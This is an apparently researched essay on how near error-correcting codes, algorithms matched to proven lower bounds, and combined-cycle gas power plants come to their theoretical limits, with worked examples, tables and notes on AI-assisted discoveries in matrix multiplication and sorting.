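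Shannon showed that a long code chosen at random will almost certainly perform well, but not how to decode it in practice. A block with k message bits has 2ᵏ possible versions, and the obvious decoder compares the received signal with each. For 250 message bits, that is about 10⁷⁵ comparisons. The search for codes that a real machine could decode took most of the next fifty years.

### Why progress stalled before 1993

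For the first few decades, researchers mostly tried to design codes whose blocks differed from one another in as many places as possible. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes the results. One of the most admired is Marcel Golay's code, which puts 12 message bits in a block of 23 and corrects any three errors. Mathematicians call it perfect because every string of 23 bits is within three changes of exactly one valid block. Yet at one error per 100,000 bits, it cuts the energy needed per message bit by a factor of only 1.7, while the Shannon limit at that rate allows a factor of about 9. The blocks were too short, and the decoders rounded each received signal to 0 or 1 before decoding, which by itself raises the energy needed by 2 to 3 dB.

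Many engineers came to believe that they could not get much closer to the Shannon limit. MacKay (1999) recalls in *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* a common view that practical communication had to stay below R₀, a rate lower than capacity. The work of one type of decoder becomes infinite at R₀, and many people supposed that this limit applied to every code. On the channel that flips 11 per cent of bits, R₀ is 0.30 and capacity is 0.50. According to Science News, the best codes of the early 1990s still carried data at only about half the rate that Shannon's theorem allows.

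In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues announced turbo codes. The sender encodes the message with a simple encoder, shuffles the message bits and encodes them again. The receiver has a simple decoder for each version. Each decoder estimates every message bit with a degree of confidence, and the other decoder starts from these estimates. After 10 to 20 exchanges, both usually produce the right message. With blocks of 1,000 to 10,000 bits, turbo codes come within 1 to 2 dB of the Shannon limit, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Capacity-approaching codes*. Because some valid blocks differ in only a few places, a few errors remain even when the signal is strong.

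### Low-density parity-check codes

The codes that came closest to the limit were more than thirty years old by then. Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in his doctoral thesis around 1960, and most of the field forgot them. Costello and Forney attribute the early neglect to the technology of the time, which was far too weak to decode them, but find it harder to explain why the neglect lasted until the mid-1990s. MacKay and his colleague Radford Neal thought they had found a new family of codes. After generalising it, they realised they had rediscovered Gallager's.

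A parity check requires a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. "Low-density" means that each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks, however long the block is. Engineers draw the code as a graph with bits on one side, checks on the other, and a line from each check to every bit it covers.

A toy code with eight bits and four checks shows how decoding works. The graph of so short a code is not really sparse, but the steps are the same. The checks are:

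| Check | Bits that must contain an even number of ones |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| D | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Suppose the channel loses bits 4, 6, 7 and 8, and the receiver gets 1 0 0 ? 0 ? ? ?. The decoder looks for a check with only one unknown bit.

1. In check A, the three known bits contain a single one, so bit 4 must be 1.
2. Bit 4 leaves one unknown bit in check B, and bit 7 must be 1. It also leaves one in check C, and bit 6 must be 1.
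3. Check D now has two ones and one unknown bit, so bit 8 must be 0.

The decoder has recovered the whole block, 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0, although half of it was missing. This method is quick, but it can stop even when only one valid block fits the received bits. This happens if the receiver gets 1 1 1 1 ? ? ? 0, because every check that could help has at least two unknown bits. Check C requires bits 5 and 6 to be equal, check B requires bits 5 and 7 to be equal, and check D then forces all three to be 0. Solving the equations together finds the answer, but takes far more work in a long block.

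When the channel corrupts bits instead of losing them, the decoder works with probabilities. Suppose a check covers three bits, and two of them are each 90 per cent likely to be 0. The third then has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, chance of being 0. If the received signal alone gives a 60 per cent chance that the third bit is 1, combining the two estimates gives a 75 per cent chance that it is 0. The decoder sends such estimates back and forth along the lines of the graph, and after many rounds most approach certainty.

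The decoder must never send an estimate back along the line it came from, or it would count the same evidence twice. Loops in the graph cause similar double counting, but more slowly. David Forney, one of the field's pioneers, compared the effect in MIT News to hearing a rumour repeatedly from the same few people and taking it for confirmation. A long, sparse graph with random connections has few short loops, so the estimates stay nearly independent for many rounds.

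### Density evolution

This independence lets engineers calculate how well a very long code will work without building it, using a method called density evolution. Guruswami (2006), in *Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes*, derives it for a channel that loses a fraction p of the bits. Take a code of rate 1/2 in which each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers six bits. Let x be the fraction of messages from checks to bits that are still blank.

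A bit has nothing to report to a check if the channel lost it and its other two checks have also sent it blanks, which happens with probability px². A check can help a bit only if it has heard from all five of its other bits. So the fraction of blank messages in the next round is

1 − (1 − px²)⁵.

Before the first round, x is 1. If the channel loses 40 per cent of the bits, x falls slowly at first, to 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 and so on, and then drops quickly towards zero. If the channel loses 45 per cent, x stops falling at about 0.89 and the decoder fails. The threshold between these two outcomes is 42.9 per cent. No code of rate 1/2 can recover from the loss of more than 50 per cent.

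The next advance was to make the graph irregular, with some bits in many more checks than others. The decoder determines the well-connected bits first, then uses them to recover the rest. Costello and Forney cite an irregular code of rate 1/2 that can repair the loss of up to 49.55 per cent of its bits, which is 99 per cent of the theoretical maximum (50 per cent).

A similar calculation works for radio noise, but the decoder's estimates are then probabilities, and the calculation has to track their whole distribution. *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) reports that a regular LDPC code with blocks of 10,000 bits came within about 1.2 dB of the limit, and a comparable turbo code within about 0.6 dB. *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke, 2001)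 reports that LDPC codes with irregular graphs and blocks of a million bits came within 0.13 dB and outperformed the best turbo codes.

In the same year, Chung and colleagues designed a code with a record threshold, in which some bits belong to only two checks and others to as many as 8,000. The code they simulated has at most 200 checks per bit and an error rate of about one bit in a million. All these results are for rate-1/2 codes that send only two signal values.

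| Code | Block length in bits | Distance from the limit | Extra signal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular LDPC | 10,000 | 1.2 dB | 32% |
| Turbo | 10,000 | 0.6 dB | 15% |
| Irregular LDPC | 1,000,000 | 0.13 dB | 3% |
| Irregular LDPC | 10,000,000 | 0.04 dB | 0.9% |
| Irregular LDPC, calculated threshold | Unlimited | 0.0045 dB | 0.1% |

Costello and Forney concluded in 2006 that coding for such channels had reached diminishing returns, "just as algebraic coding theory had by 1971". But in 1971 algebraic coding had run out of improvements while still far from the limit, so a better designer could have gained a great deal. By 2001 codes were so close to the limit that a better designer could have saved almost no more signal power.

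### Polar codes

Chung and colleagues relied on calculation and simulation, and did not prove that LDPC codes with this kind of decoder can get arbitrarily close to capacity on a channel with radio noise. According to Guruswami, such a proof existed in 2006 only for channels that lose bits. For channels that flip bits, an older construction could approach capacity, but its decoding time grew exponentially as the gap to capacity shrank.

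Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, published in 2009, provably reach capacity on every channel that takes binary inputs and treats zeros and ones alike. Their basic step gives one bit a worse channel and another a better one. Suppose a channel loses half the bits at random and the sender has two bits, a and b. The sender transmits b and the sum a + b, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The receiver works out a first, which requires both transmitted bits, so it fails 75 per cent of the time. Once it has a, either transmitted bit is enough to give b, so it fails only 25 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is still 50 per cent.

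Applying the same step to pairs of these pairs gives loss rates of 93.75, 56.25, 43.75 and 6.25 per cent. After many repetitions, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the fraction of nearly perfect ones equals the channel's capacity. The sender puts the message in the nearly perfect positions and fixes the others at values the receiver already knows.

In 2013 *Polar Codes* showed that the required block length grows only polynomially as the gap to capacity shrinks, so the exponential growth in the older construction is avoidable. Polynomial growth can still be steep, and at practical lengths polar codes with the basic decoder perform worse than good LDPC codes.

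### The cost of short blocks

Shannon's limit assumes that blocks can be arbitrarily long. Real messages are often short, and a receiver cannot finish decoding a block until enough of it has arrived. At one megabit per second, a block of ten million bits takes ten seconds to arrive, which is too long a delay for a phone call.

Short blocks perform worse because random variation in the noise affects them more. *Quantized Polar Code Decoders* (2019) explains that an unusually large share of the signals in a short block may carry little information, whereas this variation evens out in a long block. A channel that flips 11 per cent of bits will flip an average of 55 in a block of 500, but about one block in a thousand will have 77 or more flipped, which is over 15 per cent. A code that fails only once in a thousand blocks has to cope with about that many errors, and the capacity of a channel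 that flips 15.3 per cent of bits is only 0.38.

Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, turned this into a general formula. The highest rate R at block length n, with a probability ε that the block fails, is approximately

R ≈ C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε).

V, the channel's dispersion, measures how much the information in each received signal varies. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability ε. For a channel that flips a fraction p of the bits, V = p(1 − p)[log₂((1 − p)/p)]², so V is 0.89 when p is 0.11. If one block in a thousand may fail, ε is 0.001 and Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09.

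At 500 bits the penalty is √(0.89/500) × 3.09 = 0.13, which leaves a rate of 0.37. *Coding in the Finite-Blocklength Regime* (2015) gives the approximation with a small extra term, log₂(n)/2n, which raises the result to 0.379. With that term included, the best possible rates are:

| Block length in bits | Highest rate | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.379 | 76% |
| 3,200 | 0.450 | 90% |
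| 340,000 | 0.495 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.497 | 99.4% |

The penalty for finite block length is inversely proportional to the square root of the length, so going from 90 to 99 per cent of capacity takes blocks about a hundred times longer. Polyanskiy and colleagues proved bounds on what any code can do, including one from a superhuman designer, and these are tight for blocks as short as about 100 bits. If a 500-bit code runs at 76 per cent of capacity, a better code of the same length therefore could not gain all of the other 24 per cent. Even a short code may have little room for improvement at its length. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) finds that some well-known short codes perform very close to the limit for their length.

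A designer can sometimes avoid the penalty by letting the receiver reply. On the internet, packets either arrive intact or go missing, and the receiver can ask for the missing ones again. This achieves the full capacity of such a channel without a long code, although each request adds a round trip of delay.

### The work of decoding

Signal power is only part of the energy that a link uses. The decoder needs energy too, and it has to work harder as the code approaches the limit. The formula for density evolution shows this for the regular code with a threshold of 42.9 per cent. Repeating it until fewer than 0.1 per cent of the messages are blank takes the following number of rounds:

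| Bits lost by the channel | Rounds of decoding |
|---|---|
| 40% | 18 |
| 42% | 31 |
| 42.9% | About 145 |
| 45% | Never succeeds |

Near the threshold, the number of decoding rounds grows with the inverse square root of the remaining distance to it, so getting a hundred times closer takes about ten times as many rounds. A better graph can move the threshold towards capacity but can't remove the slowdown. MIT OpenCourseWare includes a theorem that, on a channel that loses bits, a code can approach capacity only if the rounds at some stage of decoding each make very little progress.

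The graph must also become denser. Gallager proved that if no check covers more than six bits, the rate on the channel that flips 11 per cent of bits cannot exceed 0.481. With twelve bits per check the bound rises to 0.499, so the density required is modest. Sason (2021), in *On Universal Properties of Capacity-Approaching LDPC Ensembles*, derives bounds on the graph's complexity for a much wider class of channels, in terms of the gap to capacity and the required error rate.

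In the code that Chung and colleagues simulated, each transmitted bit belongs to six checks on average. Each round of decoding sends a message both ways between every bit and each of its checks. That makes 24 messages per bit of data, or 2,400 over a hundred rounds. This much decoding is worthwhile for a space probe, which has little power to transmit with and a large ground station to decode its signal. Over a few centimetres, the decoder can easily use more energy than the transmitter, so an engineer who wants to minimise total energy should stay well short of the Shannon limit and use a stronger signal with a simpler code.

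### Machine-designed codes

Computers already did part of the design in 2001. People chose the family of codes and worked out density evolution, a quick way to score a candidate code. A program then searched for the best mix of connections by making small changes and keeping those that helped. Neural networks can now do more of the design, including the form of the code and the decoder.

No code a machine finds can save more than 0.9 per cent of the signal power that Chung and colleagues' simulated code needs on the same channel at the same rate. This ceiling applies to the newest codes, from 2025 and 2026, and to any later ones. There is more to gain with short blocks and with decoders that do little computation. But beating one older code in these cases is weak evidence of an advance, because the older code may have been far from the limit for its length or have had a weaker decoder. A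 fair test would compare both codes with the finite-length limit and allow their decoders the same amount of computation.

### Networks and the remaining headroom

Shannon's formula covers one sender and one receiver, but a phone network has many of both, and their signals interfere. Theorists know the capacity when several phones transmit to one mast in steady noise. They don't know it in general for two pairs of radios that interfere with each other, or even for a single pair with a third radio relaying the signal. So nobody can say how close a whole network is to its limit. Even if every link had a nearly perfect code, a superhuman designer might still gain from better ways of sharing the airwaves.

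The headroom in coding therefore depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Headroom |
|---|---|
| Signal power, blocks of ten million bits | At most 1.009 |
| Data rate, blocks of 500 bits | Small for the best known codes, measured against the limit for that length |
| Energy used by the decoder | Up to about 10,000 for each switch on the chip, if the Landauer limit is the only constraint, and more if a decoder needs fewer switches |
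| Total data rate of a network | Unknown, because the capacity is unknown |

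## Algorithms that match proven lower bounds

The theoretical limit for an algorithm is a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Once someone finds an algorithm that needs only that many, no designer can reduce the number further. But the proof applies only to the stated kind of algorithm and the kinds of steps counted.

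### Sorting a million items

Sorting n items by comparison takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible. For a million items, the bound is about 18.49 million. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves by comparing their front items, takes at most 18.95 million, which is 2.5 per cent above the bound (a headroom of 1.025). It may be impossible to close even this small gap completely. For 12 items the bound is 29, but Mark Wells showed by computer search in 1965 that every method needs at least 30 comparisons in the worst case.

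Radix sort avoids the bound by not comparing items. To sort a million six-digit numbers, the program puts each number into one of ten trays according to its last digit, stacks the trays in order, and repeats this for the next digit to the left. Numbers with the same digit stay in the order they already had, so after six passes the list is sorted. This takes six million placements. Each placement has ten possible outcomes instead of two, so it can rule out more orders than a comparison. The method needs items made of digits or letters, and longer items need more passes.

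Quantum search also matches its bound. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one marked item among N by checking about (π/4)√N times. For a million items, that is 785 checks, compared with an average of 500,000 on an ordinary computer. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that the number of checks must grow at least as fast as √N, and Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no quantum algorithm can match Grover's chance of success with fewer checks. But these proofs assume no knowledge of where the item is. If the list is a million names in alphabetical order, an ordinary computer can find one in 20 steps by repeatedly halving the range.

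### Two expected barriers that fell in 2025

Researchers sometimes mistake a bound on one kind of algorithm for a bound on the whole problem, as happened with finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm of 1959 repeatedly picks the nearest point it has not yet dealt with. Its best version takes a number of steps proportional to m + n log n for n points and m links.

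Suppose roads lead directly from the starting point to n towns, and their lengths are the numbers in a list. Dijkstra's algorithm visits the towns in order of distance, so it sorts the list, and any comparison-based method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons to do that. *Single-Source Bottleneck Path Algorithm Faster than Sorting for Sparse Graphs* (2018) calls this a "sorting barrier" to faster versions of the algorithm, and overcomes it for the related problem of finding the routes with the greatest capacity.

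The proof applies only to algorithms that put the points in order. The shortest-path problem requires only the distances, and in the example the road lengths already are the distances. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*. Their algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to m log^(2/3) n, which is fewer than Dijkstra's takes on networks with few links per point.

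Dijkstra's algorithm spends much of its time sorting the points on the boundary of the explored region. The new algorithm first extends every path from that boundary by a few links, without sorting, which finds the shortest routes to nearby points. Any boundary point that is still needed must lead to many other points. Only a few boundary points can do so, and the algorithm keeps only those.

For a million points, the logarithmic factor falls from 20 to about 7.4. The algorithm is more complicated than Dijkstra's, so the extra work in each step could cancel this saving. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) lowers the factor further, to slightly more than the square root of log n, for networks whose links run both ways. Nobody has proved that finding the shortest paths must take much longer than reading the network, so it is unknown how much further the running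 time could fall.

The other case concerns hash tables, which programs use to store items and find them again quickly. For each item, the program calculates a sequence of slots to try. If the first slot is full, it tries the next. If the sequences are random and a fraction δ of the slots is free, storing one more item, or finding it later, takes about 1/δ attempts, or 100 in a table that is 99 per cent full. The average over all the items in the table is only about ln(1/δ), or 4.6.

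Andrew Yao proved in 1985 that this average is the best possible for "greedy" methods, which put each item in the first free slot they try and never move it. He also conjectured that no greedy method could do much better than 1/δ for the hardest items to find.

*Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* (Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul, 2025) disproved the conjecture with a greedy method that divides the table into sections of decreasing size and tries only a few slots in each before moving on. In the worst case, the expected number of attempts grows only with the square of log(1/δ). The paper's second method looks beyond the first free slot before choosing where to put an item. This makes it non-greedy, so Yao's theorem doesn't apply to it, and the average number of attempts to find an item stays below a constant however full the table is.

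Both advances needed a new idea rather than new equipment or data, and a belief that the problems were closed may have discouraged researchers from looking for one. Krapivin was an undergraduate when he began the work on hash tables, and he hadn't heard of Yao's conjecture.

### The gap in matrix multiplication

For decades, matrix multiplication was the standard example of a wide gap between the best algorithm and the best lower bound. Computers multiply matrices (square tables of numbers) in graphics, weather forecasting and AI. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can apply it repeatedly to smaller blocks. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando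 el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 1,073,741,824 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 282,475,249 by Strassen's.

The number of multiplications Strassen's method uses to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^2.807. Theorists look for the lowest possible exponent, which they call ω. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that ω can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries and any algorithm must output them all. Many researchers thought ω was exactly 2.

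AI systems first contributed algorithms for small matrices. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, which according to Quanta Magazine (2022) rediscovered Strassen's algorithm and surpassed it in some cases. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. In this system, language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the formulas. When applied recursively at five levels to multiply 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method takes about 255 million multiplications, 10 per cent fewer than Strassen's.

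Even for 3 × 3 matrices, there is a gap between the best known multiplication method and the proven lower bound. The record has been 23 multiplications since 1976. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large collection of methods that use 23, and cites a lower bound of 21 from October 2026. The headroom is therefore at most 23/21, or about 1.10.

For large matrices, the best proven exponent fell only from 2.3755 to 2.371177 between 1990 and August 2026. The last of these improvements came from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), which reformulated the calculation behind the earlier records and used AlphaEvolve to refine the program that carried it out. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its unreleased models that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. That proof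 lowered the best proven exponent 28 times as much as all the work from 1990 to August 2026.

| Year | Source of the bound | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| | Schoolbook method | 3 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1987 | Strassen's laser method | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains where the improvement came from. Strassen's laser method starts with a formula that computes many small matrix products with few multiplications but mixes the products together. It then discards terms until the remaining products are separate. Strassen would have gained more by assembling the small products into a large one, but an index that numbers rows in one product numbers columns in another, so they don't fit together directly.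 OpenAI's model proved that they can fit together if there are enough copies of the formula, with an overhead that becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. This alone lowers the exponent of Strassen's 1987 method from 2.479 to 2.322, which is lower than every record set in the next 39 years. Using formulas for multiplying polynomials lowers it further, to 2.25.

Researchers outside OpenAI have since written their own versions of the proof, so the upper bound doesn't depend on OpenAI's alone. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof from complex numbers to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explicitly constructs a fast algorithm, which OpenAI's proof had only shown to exist.

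On 24 November 2026 OpenAI went further and claimed that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that this would refute the conjecture that multiplying matrices takes almost no longer than writing them down. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any algorithm would need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The proof assumes a faster algorithm and derives from it an impossibly small circuit for checking that the entries in several lists are all different.

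This claim needs more caution than the upper bound. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but according to iXBT it covers only algorithms that never divide. That restriction may matter little, since Strassen proved in 1973 that division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications for problems of this type over the real or complex numbers. But when the claim appeared, nobody had announced an independent expert review. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts after experts found a significant error.

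If the lower bound holds, matrix multiplication will join comparison sorting as a problem whose best algorithm matches its lower bound, but for matrix multiplication the match would be only in the exponent. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Strassen's method takes about 95 times the claimed minimum of about 3 million multiplications. A better designer could still make large gains at the sizes people use, unless someone proves a stronger bound for those sizes.

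### Problems without a strong lower bound

An algorithm can also go unbeaten for decades without a proof that it is the best. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, is a common step in processing sound, images and radio signals. Computing it directly takes about n² steps for n samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

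In the next sixty years, no one found a method with slower growth or proved that none exists. Jacques Morgenstern showed in 1973 that an algorithm needs about ½ n log₂ n steps if it only adds and multiplies by small constants. His argument doesn't cover algorithms that use large constants.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI claimed a method that takes about n√(log n) steps. OpenAI also claimed a matching lower bound for circuits that only add and multiply by constants, and put the main claims into Lean. For a million samples, √(log₂ n) is about 4.5, compared with 20 for log₂ n, but the new method could still be slower if each step takes more work.

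Multiplying whole numbers has a similar history. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that the best method for numbers of n digits takes about n log n steps. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, gives a method that fast. Nobody had proved the other half of the conjecture, that no method could be faster, and OpenAI now claims to have a faster one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, passes on the assessment that it isn't practical. Decades without progress had not proved that these algorithms were at their limits, and if OpenAI's claims hold, they were not.

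### Operation counts and running time

The bounds so far count operations, but users care how long a program takes. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev system improved a running time without getting closer to a bound. It searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort up to five items, since larger sorting programs use such routines many times. It cut the instructions from 18 to 17 for three items and from 46 to 42 for five. The human routine for three items already used three comparisons, the fewest possible, and AlphaDev removed an instruction that moved data. DeepMind reported that the new routines were up to 70 per cent faster on short lists but only about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a standard C++ library adopted them.

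A method that uses fewer multiplications can still run slower, because such methods need extra additions and move more data. D'Alberto (2023), in *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster*, tested methods recently discovered by AI and found them not yet ready to replace Strassen's in practice. The proof of the 9/4 exponent is even further from practice. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it offers "no competitive finite matrix size".

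Gwern Branwen's point that two programs can slow down in the same way on larger tasks while one is far faster has a striking example in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), by Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues. They multiplied two matrices with 4,096 rows by the schoolbook method. Every version of their program did the same 137 billion additions and multiplications on the same computer:

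| Version | Seconds | Speed relative to Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C on all 18 processor cores | 69.8 | 366 |
| Work divided into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Several numbers per instruction | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| Instructions chosen by hand for this processor | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Python does a lot of extra work for each multiplication, such as checking each number's type. The largest gain after the change of language came from dividing the work into blocks, which made the program 18 times as fast. A processor can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so the program saves time by using each number as often as possible after fetching it.

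The fastest version ran at about 40 per cent of the computer's maximum speed, so its remaining headroom on that machine with that method was a factor of about 2.5, not 62,806. Expert programmers had already built libraries that multiply matrices about as fast, so a superhuman designer would gain little on the best existing code for this task. Most software has not been optimised this carefully. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) lists reliability, compatibility and ease of maintenance among the properties that matter more to programmers than speed, and calls performance "the currency of computing" because programmers trade it for those properties. A designer who could program carefully with little effort could make much of that software faster while giving up less of the other properties.

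## Heat engines and the Carnot limit

The Carnot limit caps the efficiency of every machine that turns heat into work. The French engineer Sadi Carnot discovered it in 1824, and the best gas-fired power stations now reach about three quarters of it.

### Deriving the limit

An engine takes in heat Qh from a source at temperature Th, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest, Qc, to surroundings at temperature Tc. Energy is conserved, so the work is Qh − Qc and the efficiency is 1 − Qc/Qh.

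The second law of thermodynamics adds that total entropy never falls. A body that gives up heat Q at temperature T loses entropy Q/T, and one that receives it gains the same amount at its own temperature. The engine returns to its starting state after each cycle, so its entropy doesn't change. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the hot source loses:

Qc/Tc ≥ Qh/Th, so Qc/Qh ≥ Tc/Th, and the efficiency is at most 1 − Tc/Th.

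In a modern gas turbine, the gas enters at about 1,600 °C, or 1,873 kelvins. If the surroundings are at 15 °C, or 288 kelvins, the Carnot limit is 1 − 288/1,873, about 85 per cent. Heating the gas by another 100 degrees would raise the limit by less than one point. Surroundings 15 degrees colder would raise it by about the same amount.

*Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (Esposito, Kawai and colleagues, 2010) also gives the amount by which an engine's efficiency falls below the Carnot limit. It is the temperature of the cold reservoir, Tc, times the entropy created in each cycle, divided by the heat taken from the hot reservoir, Qh. An engine therefore loses efficiency wherever it creates entropy, such as through friction, combustion, or heat flow from a hotter body to a cooler one.

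### The combined cycle

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which drive the compressor and a generator. The gas leaves current machines at up to about 650 °C, so a gas turbine alone turns only around 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity.

A combined-cycle plant uses this exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. In an example from Mines Paris' *Combined Cycle Power Plants*, the gas cools from 1,300 to 500 °C in the gas turbine, and the steam plant works between 450 and 30 °C. If the gas turbine converts 43 per cent of the energy and the steam turbine converts 36 per cent of what remains, the plant's efficiency is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.36, or about 64 per cent.

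### The records and how their owners counted them

| Plant | Date | Efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irsching, Germany | May 2011 | 60.75% | Net |
| Düsseldorf, Germany | January 2016 | About 61.5% | Net |
| Bouchain, France | April 2016 | 62.22% | Net |
| Nishi-Nagoya, Japan | March 2018 | 63.08% | Gross |
| Keadby 2, United Kingdom | May 2024 | 64.18% | Not stated |

*Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports that Siemens measured the Irsching figure in a test run. The Düsseldorf figure comes from Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record*. GE Vernova, which supplied the turbines for Bouchain and Nishi-Nagoya, gives a net figure for Bouchain and a gross figure for Nishi-Nagoya. Gross efficiency ignores the electricity that the plant's own pumps and fans use, typically about 1.6 per cent of the output. Subtracting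 that would put Nishi-Nagoya at about 62.1 per cent net, slightly below Bouchain.

Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists Keadby 2 as the record holder. Modern Power Systems reports that outside companies evaluated the tests, with results corrected to standard weather conditions, but doesn't say whether the record figure is net or gross. If it is gross, the net figure is about 63.2 per cent. A new unit at Anji in China came very close to the record in late 2025, reaching 64.15 per cent according to AKP's *High-efficiency gas turbine boosts low-carbon power supply in China* (2025), which also doesn't say whether its figure is net or gross.

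The energy of the fuel also depends on how it is counted. Burning natural gas produces water vapour, which would release more heat if it condensed. The higher heating value includes this heat, and the lower heating value leaves it out. The two can differ by up to 10 per cent, according to Gülen's *Steam Turbine*. Manufacturers normally use the lower value when they quote efficiencies. The record announcements don't specify which value they use, but if Keadby 2's figure is based on the lower one, its efficiency would be only about 58 per cent on the higher one.

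The efficiency record rose by at most 3.4 percentage points in 13 years. *Cooking With Gas* (Kover, 2017) reported that the manufacturer GE expected to reach 65 per cent net efficiency by the early 2020s. In May 2026, POWER reported that the owners of a new Turkish plant with one of GE's largest turbines expected the plant to exceed 63 per cent.

### Where the other 20 points go

Part of the gap between 64 and 85 per cent arises because most of the heat enters the gas below its peak temperature. Compressing air to 22 times its original pressure heats it to about 424 °C in the ideal case. The flame then takes it from there to 1,600 °C. Can Gülen, an engineer at the construction company Bechtel, replaces this range with a single effective temperature:

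(1,873 − 697) / ln(1,873/697) ≈ 1,190 kelvins.

A perfect engine that takes in heat at 1,190 kelvins and releases it at 288 has an efficiency of 76 per cent. The other losses depend on the machinery. A rough account is possible for a plant that Gülen describes elsewhere, with a gas turbine that is 43 per cent efficient and a steam cycle that captures 76 per cent of the work available from the exhaust, here taken to be at 650 °C:

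| Source of loss | Points lost | Efficiency remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None (Carnot limit at 1,600 °C) | | 84.6% |
| Heat enters below the peak temperature | 8.8 | 75.8% |
| Gas turbine: blade cooling, friction, leaks and imperfect combustion | 5.9 | 69.9% |
| Steam cycle, including heat lost up the chimney | 6.5 | 63.4% |

The table starts with heat at 1,600 °C, so it omits much of the loss from combustion. In principle, nearly all of the fuel's energy could become work. Burning the fuel turns that energy into heat, and even a perfect engine could convert only 76 per cent of that heat into work under these conditions. Combustion therefore loses potential work equal to about 24 per cent of the fuel's energy, twice as much as all the losses in the machinery.

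A designer who keeps the same peak temperature and compression could therefore raise efficiency by a factor of at most about 1.2 (75.8/63.4). The Carnot limit allows a factor of about 1.3.

### Losses that a designer could cut

In *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects*, Gülen calculates how much a 1,600 °C gas turbine could improve without a steam cycle. Its efficiency is 41.4 per cent, and removing every avoidable loss would raise it to 53.4 per cent. The ideal efficiency for its compression is 58.7 per cent. Gülen attributes the remaining 5.3-point gap to irreversible combustion and thinks it is unavoidable. A combined-cycle plant would gain less than 12 points from removing the avoidable losses, because its steam turbine already recovers some of the energy that the gas turbine wastes.

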